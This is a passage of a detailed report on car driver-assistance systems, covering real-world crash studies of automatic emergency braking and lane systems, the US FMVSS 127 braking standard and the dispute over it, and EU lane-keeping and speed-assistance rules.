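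PARTS used logistic regression to make this kind of correction for many factors at once, including the driver's age and gender, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, road surface, speed limit, state, type of vehicle and model year. In the published counts, cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were in 364,432 comparison crashes, against 467,649 and 618,350 for cars without it. Without these controls, the counts give a reduction of 58%, nine percentage points more than the final estimate.

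### Newer cars and difficult conditions

The estimated reduction rises from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. Better sensors and software could plausibly explain the rise, but the later figure depends on an assumption. By 2020, so many new cars had AEB that PARTS had too few without it for a comparison. PARTS therefore measured how the crash record of cars without AEB changed across model years 2015 to 2019, and assumed the trend continued. It then subtracted the projected change from the results for newer cars, to avoid attributing that change to AEB.

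If PARTS underestimated the trend by just 2% a year, the odds ratio for a 2022 car would be about 0.51 instead of 0.48. The reduction would then be 49%, and half of the apparent improvement would disappear.

PARTS found that AEB reduced crashes less on bends, on wet or icy roads and in the dark, which fits the difficulties with path prediction, grip and cameras. The reduction was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry, although there were fewer of these crashes to study. Models that failed NHTSA's braking tests did worse on the road, which is some evidence that the tests are useful.

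The reduction in crashes was smaller for heavier vehicles, by about 4 percentage points for each extra 1,000 pounds of maximum loaded weight. PARTS found no statistically significant reduction for the heaviest pickups. Weight may not be the cause, since pickups also differ from cars in other ways, including how people use them.

AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes on roads with low speed limits. This is harder to explain, because braking has its greatest advantage over swerving at low speed. However, the speed limit is a poor guide to how fast vehicles were going, and many rear-end crashes on motorways happen in slow queues.

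Automatic emergency braking reduced crashes less for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports reductions of 52% for drivers under 25, 50% for those aged 25 to 64, 42% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35% for those aged 75 or over. PARTS has not established why. Older drivers may more often press the accelerator by mistake, which can cancel the braking, or they may have different kinds of rear-end crash.

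In its 2026 study, PARTS instead looked for conditions in which cars with AEB made up an unusually large share of front-to-rear crashes, and again found this among older drivers, on bends and on wintry roads. The findings are useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses, but they are not a new estimate of how well AEB works.

### Checking the method against mileage

The comparison-crash method fails if AEB changes how often other drivers hit the car from behind. False braking could make such crashes more common.

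PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with odometer readings from 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups. The readings came from dealers' workshops and the vehicles' own data connections. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 50% (47% to 53%) when measured by crashes per mile, and by 48% (44% to 51%) when measured against comparison crashes, using the same controls.

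The study also found that other drivers hit cars with AEB from behind 6% less often per mile, with an interval of 1% to 10%. When the calculation treated each vehicle separately, the interval ran from a 3% increase to a 14% reduction, so the true effect may be zero. If the 6% figure is right, the comparison-crash method slightly understates the benefit. An odds ratio that should be 0.50 comes out as 0.53 (0.50/0.94), so a 50% reduction appears as 47%.

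The 6% figure is also relevant to the complaints about false braking. If AEB often caused crashes of this kind, cars with it should have more of them, and they do not. A particular model could still have a bad system, because its effect might not show up in an average over nine carmakers.

These crashes are rare. The cars without AEB ran into another vehicle 5,213 times in 23.7 billion miles, or about once every 4.5 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, that is one crash in about 380 years of driving. Halving that rate means that roughly 750 cars with AEB prevent one such crash each year. The number of cars needed is probably smaller, because the count leaves out crashes that involved three or more vehicles or weren't reported to the police. Still, most owners will never have a crash that AEB would have prevented.

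### Injuries

The January 2025 study counted all crashes together, from those with minor damage to those with deaths. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published that November, grouped crashes by the worst injury the police recorded.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
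| "Moderate or worse" injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The middle label is misleading because the group includes every crash in which the police suspected at least a minor injury, and suspected minor injuries account for nearly 90% of it. For model years 2021 to 2023 the reduction in this group was 58.5%, which NHTSA's web page on the project, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, rounds up to "approaching 60%". The PARTS report is inconsistent about whether the improvement since 2015 is statistically significant for these crashes. It is not significant according to the results chapter, but it is according to the discussion.

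The reduction in crashes with AEB is smallest for the most serious ones, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. This is surprising because AEB can make a crash less serious without preventing it, for example by slowing the car enough that someone is bruised instead of breaking a leg. PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. At high speeds, AEB also tends to brake too late to do more than soften the impact. Even so, preventing about four in ten serious and fatal rear-end crashes would be a large benefit.

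PARTS could not reliably estimate the effect on deaths alone because its data included too few fatal crashes. It plans to use a national database of fatal crashes instead.

### Why the pedestrian results are weaker

Pedestrian AEB has a smaller and less certain effect. In the January 2025 study, PARTS found a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles (interval 3% to 14%). For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 10% (interval 1.5% to 18%).

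IIHS had earlier reached a much higher figure. According to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes of all severities and 30% fewer with injuries. The underlying paper, Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), compared cars of the same model with and without the system, where it was optional. Cicchino measured crashes both per insured vehicle year and against comparison crashes. These methods gave reductions of 25% and 27%, so the choice between them does not explain the gap with PARTS.

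Some of the gap may exist because PARTS counted cyclists, people on scooters and people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, and not every system can detect them. Chance could also contribute, since IIHS analyzed nearly 1,500 crashes and PARTS analyzed about 17,000.

The controls are probably the main reason the two estimates differ. Before any controls, PARTS's counts imply a reduction of about 26%, almost the same as the IIHS estimate, but the controls remove nearly two-thirds of that reduction. Pedestrian AEB is concentrated in newer cars, and PARTS attributes part of their better record to other differences between old and new models. Cicchino avoided much of this problem by comparing similar vehicles with and without the system, but the people who paid extra for it may have been more careful drivers. The evidence therefore suggests that pedestrian AEB prevents some pedestrian crashes, perhaps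 between a tenth and a quarter.

Cicchino's more detailed results show why pedestrian AEB may not save many lives even if the higher figure is right. For nearly 650 of the crashes, police reports gave the lighting, the speed limit and the movement of the car. Pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light. It made no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with a speed limit of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

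The physical reasons are fairly clear. At 50 mph a car needs about 30 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 1 g after a delay of only 0.2 seconds. On an unlit road, a camera may not recognise someone in dark clothing at that distance, and the software also needs time to predict whether the person will step out. In a turn, the car's path changes quickly and the pedestrian may enter the camera's view late.

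PARTS did not find that lighting changed the effect of pedestrian AEB, but this is weak evidence against Cicchino's finding that it does. The overall reduction was only 9%, so any difference between day and night is likely to be small, and PARTS used a cautious statistical rule that can miss real differences.

IIHS also tested eight small SUVs on a dark track. A Volkswagen Taos with only radar did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. The two best performers at night combined a camera with radar, yet three others with both did no better than the two with only cameras. Adding radar is therefore not enough by itself, because results also depend on how the software uses the sensors. The systems that did better at night were too new to appear in Cicchino's crash data, which may mean some carmakers were already improving how their cars detect pedestrians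 in the dark.

### The reflective clothing test

People who walk or work near traffic at night often wear reflective clothing so that drivers can see them. In a study published in January 2025, IIHS checked whether this clothing also helps pedestrian AEB. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track, in some trials with no road lighting and in others with one of two levels of crosswalk lighting. The dummy's outfits included plain black clothes, a reflective jacket, and reflective strips marking its limbs.

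The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The Subaru Forester hit it once. When the dummy wore the strips on its limbs, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed. But with high beams on and no road lighting, both slowed substantially for the dummy in black.

This result is worrying for road workers, because clothing that makes them obvious to a driver may prevent the car from detecting them. The software may have learned to recognise people in ordinary clothes, and so fail to identify bright strips on a dark background as a person. The Forester's performance shows that the problem is avoidable.

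The test covered only three models, so its failure rates are weak evidence about cars in general, but it does show a weakness in ratings. Carrier Management reports that the CR-V had earned "advanced" in IIHS's night-time rating, one grade below the Forester's "superior". The dummies in that rating wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a carmaker can do well with software that fails on other clothing.

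### How far to trust the estimates

Carmakers have an interest in showing that their systems work, and they help to run PARTS. The US Department of Transportation pays for all of it, according to NHTSA, and MITRE does the analysis. But the partners have one vote each and must agree unanimously on every study, so in effect any carmaker could block one it disliked. PARTS also keeps brands anonymous by requiring at least three carmakers in every vehicle category it reports, so a buyer cannot find out whose AEB is worst.

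However, the published results do not look like advertising. PARTS reported a pedestrian benefit only a third the size of the IIHS estimate, and no significant benefit for the heaviest pickups. The larger risk comes from results that stay unpublished, especially the differences between brands. The nine carmakers in the January 2025 study accounted for more than 80% of US sales but did not include Tesla, which has since joined PARTS.

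A more serious objection is that cautious people may be more likely to buy cars with AEB. PARTS controlled for age, gender and type of car, but it had no direct measure of how carefully people drive. Its controls lowered the estimate from 58% to 49%, so better ones might lower it further.

Two comparisons together make it unlikely that cautious buyers account for more than a modest part of the 49%. If they explained most of it, their caution should also have clearly reduced other kinds of crashes. But PARTS found that cars with only a lane departure warning ran off the road just 2% less often than cars with no lane system, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars with AEB also differed from the others by only 6% in how often other drivers hit them from behind. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a careful driver may keep a longer gap to the car ahead without differing in other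 ways.

Police reports also do not show whether AEB was switched on or whether it braked. PARTS had data only on whether the factory had fitted AEB, so its estimate is the average effect of having AEB in the car, including cars whose drivers had disabled it. This average probably understates how well AEB works when it is on, but it is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to require AEB.

The missing information also makes it hard to separate the effect of braking from that of the warning, because every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning. Some drivers who avoided a crash may have braked in response to the alert before the car did, so the 49% reflects the combined effect of the warning and the braking. The PARTS data also can't be used to distinguish crashes that never happened from those so minor that nobody called the police.

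Insurance claims include some crashes that are missing from police reports. According to PARTS, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has found that some driver-assistance systems reduce claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%. That figure is lower partly because these claims come from many kinds of crash, including some that AEB isn't designed to prevent. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the brakes, researchers would need the cars' records of what each system did before the impact.

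## The US emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127

No federal rule will require new cars in the United States to have AEB until September 2029 at the earliest. Nearly all of them already have it, because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. IIHS and NHTSA brokered the pledge. Its last milestone covered vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds, such as the Ford F-250 pickup. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on December 2 that the industry had reached that milestone. Stellantis, the last of the five companies that sell such vehicles, fitted AEB to every one it built in the year to August 2026.

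The pledge's performance threshold is low. A system qualifies if it slows the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approaches a stationary target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph therefore passes. The pledge does not cover pedestrians, although many current systems detect them.

NHTSA also encourages better systems through the New Car Assessment Program, its ratings for car buyers. The agency added AEB tests to the program in model year 2018, and about 65% of new vehicles met them by 2022. In December 2024 it decided to add pedestrian AEB and update the existing AEB tests from model year 2026, but it later postponed the change by a year (NHTSA, 2025). Shepardson reported for Reuters that carmakers had asked for a delay because the agency had not published test procedures for a new rating of how well a car's design protects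 pedestrians it hits.

NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, explains why the agency did not think pledges and ratings were enough. The vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 25 mph, the highest speed in the pledge. Buyers may also care less about pedestrian AEB because it protects someone outside the car. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians. Congress had also ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write an AEB standard. The agency proposed one in June 2023 and published the final standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in May 2024.

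### What the standard requires

The current eCFR text of *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds built from September 1, 2029. Small-volume manufacturers have an extra year. These vehicles must warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between about 6 and 90 mph. The upper limit for pedestrians is about 45 mph.

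NHTSA does not test up to 90 mph. In its track tests the car must avoid all contact with the target, at any speed the agency picks from these ranges:

| Target | What the driver does | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | Nothing | 6–50 mph | Day |
| Stopped car | Brakes too gently | 43–62 mph | Day |
| Car moving at 12 mph | Nothing | 25–50 mph | Day |
| Car moving at 12 mph | Brakes too gently | 43–62 mph | Day |
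| Car ahead that starts braking | Nothing, or brakes too gently | 31 or 50 mph | Day |
| Adult walking across from the right | Nothing | 6–37 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing faster from the left | Nothing | 6–37 mph | Day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | Nothing | 6–31 mph | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | Nothing | 6–34 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | Nothing | 6–40 mph | Day and dark |

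The top test speed of 62 mph cited in most summaries of the rule applies only when the driver is already braking. In that test, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. At that rate a car needs nearly 100 metres to stop from 62 mph, so the system has to add braking force to stop in time. If the driver does not brake, the highest test speed is 50 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph the system must brake, but the rule has no test of whether it prevents the crash.

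In the dark tests, the track has at most 0.2 lux of light, roughly that of a full moon, and the car has to pass with low beams and again with high beams. All the tests take place on a straight, dry track, so they don't cover bends or wet roads, where PARTS found AEB less effective.

Two tests check for false activation, both at 50 mph in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver, so it may still brake briefly and lightly.

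The system must also monitor itself and light a dashboard warning if a fault or dirt over a sensor prevents it from meeting the standard. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. They may let AEB turn off in certain modes, such as towing, but it must normally turn back on when the car next starts. The standard would not allow the off button that Honda's lawyers cited in court.

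### Estimated lives and costs

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 more lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 more injuries a year than existing AEB does. To calculate this, the agency compared the average car in its tests with the best one and assumed that every car would become as good as the best.

NHTSA expected the rule to cost about $354 million a year, or around $23 per new vehicle. In a November 2024 reply to objections, it put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs (NHTSA, 2024). The estimated cost is low because NHTSA assumed that most cars would need only new software and that 5% would need an extra radar.

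The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for carmakers in the United States, surveyed its members and estimated a cost of $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA replied that the upper figure included lidar and head-up displays, which the standard does not require. Based on the agency's benefit-cost ratio, the rule would break even at roughly $390 to $480 per vehicle, so it would still be worthwhile at the Alliance's lower figure but not at anything close to the upper one.

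### The dispute over avoiding all contact

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and Glickenhaus, a small sports-car maker, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They mainly objected that carmakers could not reliably meet it. No car in NHTSA's research had passed every run. At 40 mph, fewer than half of the models avoided the car ahead every time, and none always avoided a pedestrian in the dark at the top test speed.

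NHTSA answered that US law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. The best car in its 2023 tests failed only three tests, all with a braking car ahead, and hit that car at about 3 mph or less. Its maker had not designed it to meet the standard, and it cost less than the average new car. NHTSA also cited rapid progress in an IIHS test in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 43.5 mph. The share of vehicles that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. These results are weaker evidence of how vehicles would perform at 62 mph or on dark roads.

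Carmakers also wanted to be allowed some failed runs, for example two out of seven. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA tests samples afterwards, and a single contact counts as a failure. A car that passes 99% of runs would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If five passes out of seven were enough, the same car would almost never fail a scenario. But a car that passed only 80% of runs would also pass a scenario 85% of the time, so a pass would be weak evidence that a car brakes reliably.

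NHTSA refused to allow several attempts in the AEB tests. It argued that its older brake standard allows them because human test drivers vary, while a robot presses the pedal in the AEB tests. This reasoning is fair for the brakes, but it doesn't address the sensors and software, which can also vary from run to run.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). NHTSA calculated that, among pedestrians alone, this would cause one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year. The companies argued that the change would reduce false braking, but it would make little difference to when a car has to brake. At 1 g, a car loses its last 6 mph in about 40 centimetres, so a car travelling at 50 mph could start braking only about a fiftieth of a second later. The change would mainly help cars that narrowly fail, such as the best one in NHTSA's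 tests.

### Would the standard cause more false braking?

The carmakers' argument about unexpected braking is stronger when applied to the full requirement. Under the earlier assumptions about braking and swerving, a car travelling at 50 mph has to start braking about 30 metres from a stopped vehicle to pass the test, although its driver could still swerve clear from 21 metres. Toyota pointed out that no system can determine what other drivers intend to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or change direction of their own accord.

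NHTSA called these concerns speculative because no petitioner had shown that false braking would become more frequent, or by how much. NHTSA had no such figures either, and its estimate of benefits assumes that the rate stays the same. But the estimated benefits are so far above the costs that extra false braking would have to cause a great deal of harm to outweigh them. The harm is probably much smaller, because few drivers deliberately get within 30 metres of a stopped car at 50 mph before steering around it.

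The Alliance also thought it unfair that NHTSA could treat false braking as a defect, and so press for a recall, when the standard pushed carmakers towards more sensitive systems. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured some people because they inflated with so much force. NHTSA rejected the comparison because those airbags needed that force to meet the standard of the time, whereas no AEB test requires a car to brake when there is no hazard. NHTSA's argument is right in principle, but defect investigations are slow, as the Honda case showed.

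Volkswagen submitted data from over 30,000 cars in Europe, where drivers may turn AEB off. Drivers did so on fewer than 0.005% of more than 12 million trips. NHTSA replied that American roads and driving habits are different. The data still suggest that an off switch would lead to few deaths, at least with systems that European drivers rarely find annoying. Drivers might turn AEB off more often in cars that brake earlier.

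### The November 2024 amendment

The petitioners won one substantive point, about the test with a child behind parked cars. The Alliance calculated that a 1.57-metre-wide car travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) would have 0.35 seconds to detect the child and start braking.

The figure is easy to check. The dummy has to cross a 1-metre gap between the parked cars and the side of the test car, then half the car's width, a total of 1.785 metres. At 5 km/h that takes 1.28 seconds. With the Alliance's braking assumptions, the car needs about 13 metres to stop. At its initial speed it would cover that distance in 0.93 seconds, which is 0.35 seconds less than the dummy takes.

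However, the permitted errors in positioning the vehicles could shrink the gap to 0.75 metres. The Alliance calculated that this left only 0.15 seconds, too little time for any system. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the layout so that the gap is always at least 1 metre.

The other changes were small. NHTSA clarified where the visual warning must appear and how to measure the alarm's sound. It also clarified that a car passes the tests if it avoids hitting the target, regardless of when it starts braking.

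### How UN Regulation 152 differs

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union, Japan and other countries apply to cars and light vans, is a different compromise. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). Above that speed, up to 60 km/h (37 mph), it may still hit the vehicle but must first slow to a permitted impact speed. A car that starts at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h (22 mph).

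| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stopped car without the driver's help | Up to 50 mph | Up to about 25 mph |
| Higher test speeds | Avoidance up to 62 mph, with some braking by the driver | Speed reduction up to 37 mph |
| Pedestrian tests in the dark | Yes | No |
| Repeating a failed run | No | Yes, within limits |
| Off switch for the driver | No | Yes |

The difference in speeds affects when the car has to brake. At 60 km/h, with the same assumptions as before, a driver can still swerve clear until 0.96 seconds before impact. The car must start braking at 1.05 seconds to avoid the crash, but it can wait until 0.76 seconds, when swerving is no longer possible, if it only has to cut the impact speed to 35 km/h. The UN limits therefore let designers follow the cautious rule of braking hard only when the driver can no longer avoid the crash. FMVSS 127 requires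 the car to brake while the driver could still swerve, but it should prevent many crashes that would still happen, at lower speed, in a car built only to the UN minimum.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called NHTSA's reply to the petitions "a disastrous decision". In January 2025 the group asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the rule and its amendment. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) contains no arguments.

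Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the amendment's effective date. The 2029 deadline did not change. At the end of February, the court put the case on hold at the government's request, which the Alliance did not oppose. The case was still on hold in late April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an overview for the law firm Nelson Mullins (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). By then the government had told the court that it was preparing to propose giving carmakers two more years to comply.

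NHTSA published the proposal on November 24, 2026. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposed main deadline of September 1, 2031, with an extra year for small-volume manufacturers. Despite that title, the change is not final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a new rule.

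The agency based the proposal on preliminary tests for its ratings programme, in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024 the agency had argued that progress was fast enough to make 2029 realistic. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it does not show whether the cars narrowly missed the standard or fell far short.

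The proposal may lead to more than a delay. NHTSA is asking for evidence on false braking and on whether carmakers can meet the standard at all, the two main issues in the 2024 petitions. It also proposes a procedure for checking that cars detect their own malfunctions. The Alliance requested such a procedure in 2024, and NHTSA then refused to put it in the rule.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety groups and insurers, opposes the extension. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), calls it "an unnecessary delay", arguing that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weak because a car can count towards the 90% and still hit a stationary vehicle at 15 mph in the test for the 2016 pledge. Chase also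 finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. These cars show that better detection is possible, but many carry sensors that would add far more than $23 to the price of a family car.

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save 362 lives a year. At that rate, two model years of cars that fall short of it could result in up to about 720 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The actual number would probably be lower, because AEB has improved since the tests behind that estimate and some carmakers may meet the standard early.

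## Lane and speed assistance required in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, has required AEB in every new car registered there since July 2024, about five years before the earliest date US rules could require it. The regulation also requires lane and speed assistance, which no US federal standard requires.

Most requirements apply first to new models submitted for approval and two years later to every new car. The table lists the main ones for driver assistance.

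| System | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| AEB for vehicles ahead | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Emergency lane keeping | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Intelligent speed assistance | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Drowsiness warning | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Reversing detection | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| AEB for pedestrians and cyclists | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Distraction warning | July 2024 | July 2026 |

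Cars with hydraulic power steering, which usually have no electric motor that could turn the wheel, had two more years to meet the lane-keeping requirement. Until then they needed only a lane departure warning.

A drowsiness warning infers tiredness from how the car is driven, typically from small, late steering corrections. A distraction warning checks whether the driver is paying attention to the road. Service-Public, the French government's information site, describes a camera behind the steering wheel and an audible alert that can sound at speeds as low as 20 km/h (12 mph). Both systems must delete their data immediately after processing and may not pass it to third parties.

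### How lane departure prevention works

Emergency lane keeping is the EU's name for a lane departure warning combined with lane departure prevention. It applies, for example, when a car drifts towards a solid line at 72 km/h (45 mph), the speed used in the EU test.

A forward camera first has to find the line. The software looks for long, bright stripes on the darker road, fits a curve to them and estimates the distance from the tyre to the nearest one. The change in that distance between images gives the sideways speed, and then:

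time to line crossing = distance to the line / sideways speed

A tyre 0.5 metres from the line and drifting at 0.5 metres per second will reach it in one second. At 0.2 metres per second it will take 2.5 seconds.

The software also checks for signs that the driver means to leave the lane, such as a turn signal or a firm turn of the wheel, and does nothing if it finds any. Otherwise it warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. If the drift continues, the power-steering motor applies a gentle torque towards the middle of the lane. Some cars instead brake the wheels on the side opposite the drift, such as the right-hand wheels when the car is drifting left, which turns the car back. When the drift stops, the torque or braking ends and the driver steers alone again.

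The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets minimum performance for the steering correction, which must work between 70 and 130 km/h (43 and 81 mph) and keep the tyre from going more than 0.3 metres over the line. This is physically easy, because stopping a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second within 0.3 metres takes an acceleration (v²/2d) of only about 0.04 g, while emergency braking can need 25 times as much. A car following a bend with a radius of nearly a kilometre at 70 km/h has the same sideways acceleration.

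It is much harder to tell whether a driver meant to cross a dashed line, because drivers may legally do so and often don't signal. The Commission therefore requires only a warning there, reasoning that unnecessary steering would prompt drivers to switch the system off. Carmakers may still choose to have the system steer at dashed lines as well. A driver who moves over to give a cyclist more room may then feel the wheel pulling back towards the cyclist. The driver must be able to overpower the steering with a force of at most 50 newtons on the wheel, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.

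The required performance also applies only on straight, flat, dry roads with markings in good condition. Bends are more demanding. If a driver falls asleep at 90 km/h (56 mph) just as a straight road enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres, with the tyre half a metre from the outer line, the car crosses the line 0.9 seconds later. By then it is moving sideways relative to the lane at 1.1 metres per second, more than twice the fastest drift in the EU test.

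Lane departure prevention acts only near the edge of the lane, but a driver could use it as a crude substitute for lane centring by letting the car wander from one line to the other. To discourage this, EU rules require an alarm if the car corrects its path twice within three minutes and the driver doesn't steer during the correction. From the third correction on, the alarm must last at least ten seconds longer each time.

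### How speed assistance finds the limit

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the speed limit and, if the car exceeds it, alerts the driver or slows the car. The driver can always exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator harder. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules.

The best systems combine a camera that reads signs with satellite positioning and a digital map. If the sources conflict, a sign with a number on it takes precedence. Many limits have no numbered sign. In much of Europe, the sign with a town's name also marks the start of the urban limit, and a sign ending one limit restores a national default. The software therefore has to determine which country the car is in and what kind of road it is on. It must identify the new limit within two seconds of the car passing a sign.

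Carmakers can choose from four kinds of response to speeding. The car can flash the limit on the display and then sound an alert, or flash it and then vibrate or stiffen the accelerator pedal. It can also stiffen the pedal without a visual warning, or limit its own speed. The alert sounds sooner at higher speeds. Where the limit is 50 km/h, it starts after six seconds at 53 km/h and after three seconds at 65 km/h. It must stop within five seconds, a cap the Commission included to limit annoyance.

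The speed limit shown on the display can be wrong. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, lists causes such as dirty or partly hidden signs, signs standing between a main road and its exit, and signs attached to other vehicles. The camera can therefore misread a speed-limit sticker on the back of a lorry as a road sign. The rules also don't require carmakers to handle limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. A car is therefore allowed to show 130 km/h on a French motorway in wet weather, when the limit drops to 110.

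To gain approval, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% on each of three road types. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, argues that this is the wrong measure. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's tests of three cars on British roads. The worst showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best scored 98.4% and 90.3%.

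Both measures can be accurate because most wrong readings are short. If every error began at a change of limit, the worst car's errors lasted on average about a third as long as a typical stretch between changes (8.7% divided by 25.7%), and the best car's about a sixth. Drivers still notice each error, however short. On a trip with 20 changes of limit, the worst car would get about five wrong and the best about two. A reading that is too low can trigger a false alert, and a speeding driver gets no warning if the reading is too high.

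All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph, which software could easily reject. These errors matter more in cars whose adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, because the car may then brake or accelerate hard for no reason. Three cars are too few to estimate how accurate speed assistance is in general, but they are enough to show that a system can be accurate over more than 90% of the distance driven and still be wrong at a quarter of the changes in limit.

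### The effect on crashes

Lane systems prevent a much smaller share of the crashes they address than AEB does. PARTS studied single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, using the same comparison-crash method as for AEB. The table gives the estimated reductions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Lane systems on the car | All crashes | With at least a suspected minor injury | Serious or fatal injury |
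|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5% to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7% to 9.4%) | Not significant |
| Warning and departure prevention | 5% (3.1% to 7.4%) | 9% (5.1% to 13.2%) | Not significant |
| Both of these and lane centring | 4% (1.3% to 7.4%) | 11% (4.9% to 15.9%) | 12% (0.9% to 21.2%) |

The results suggest that steering helps and that a warning alone does little. PARTS describes the benefit as greatest and most consistent in cars with lane centring, but the intervals in the last two rows overlap almost completely, so the data do not show that centring adds anything. PARTS found that newer AEB systems work better than older ones, but it did not find this for lane systems.

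IIHS had earlier found a larger effect for warnings. Cicchino's *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (2018) estimated that they reduced relevant crashes by 11% and relevant crashes with injuries by 21%. Cicchino included sideswipes and head-on crashes, in which warnings may be more useful. PARTS left these out because police reports often don't show which car left its lane. The cars were also older models on which the warning was often an optional extra, so the buyers who chose it may have been unusually careful.

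The PARTS figures are probably low for several reasons. Many cars leave the road because the driver took a bend too fast, skidded on ice or swerved around an animal, and a gentle correction from lane departure prevention can't prevent those crashes. The camera may also fail to find the markings. Even a successful correction may not be enough, because the car is still moving and the driver may still be asleep or drunk, whereas AEB can end an emergency by stopping the car.

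The comparison crashes are also a worse match for lane systems than for AEB. Cars tend to run off the road on fast rural routes, while other drivers tend to hit them from behind in busier traffic. If owners of cars with lane systems do an unusual amount of either kind of driving, the estimate will be too high or too low.

Finally, as with AEB, the estimates include cars whose drivers had switched the systems off. As an invented example, suppose lane departure prevention stops 35% of the crashes it could affect, only 30% of road-departure crashes are of that kind, and half of drivers leave it on. It would then prevent 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 5%, of road-departure crashes. A system that works fairly well can therefore have a small effect on the road.

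Speed assistance has no crash study on the scale of PARTS. The case for it rests mostly on the well-established link between speed and injury, and on how common speeding is. IIHS's 2026 draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* cites a US survey in which half of drivers admitted exceeding a freeway limit by 15 mph in the past month.

### How often drivers switch the systems off

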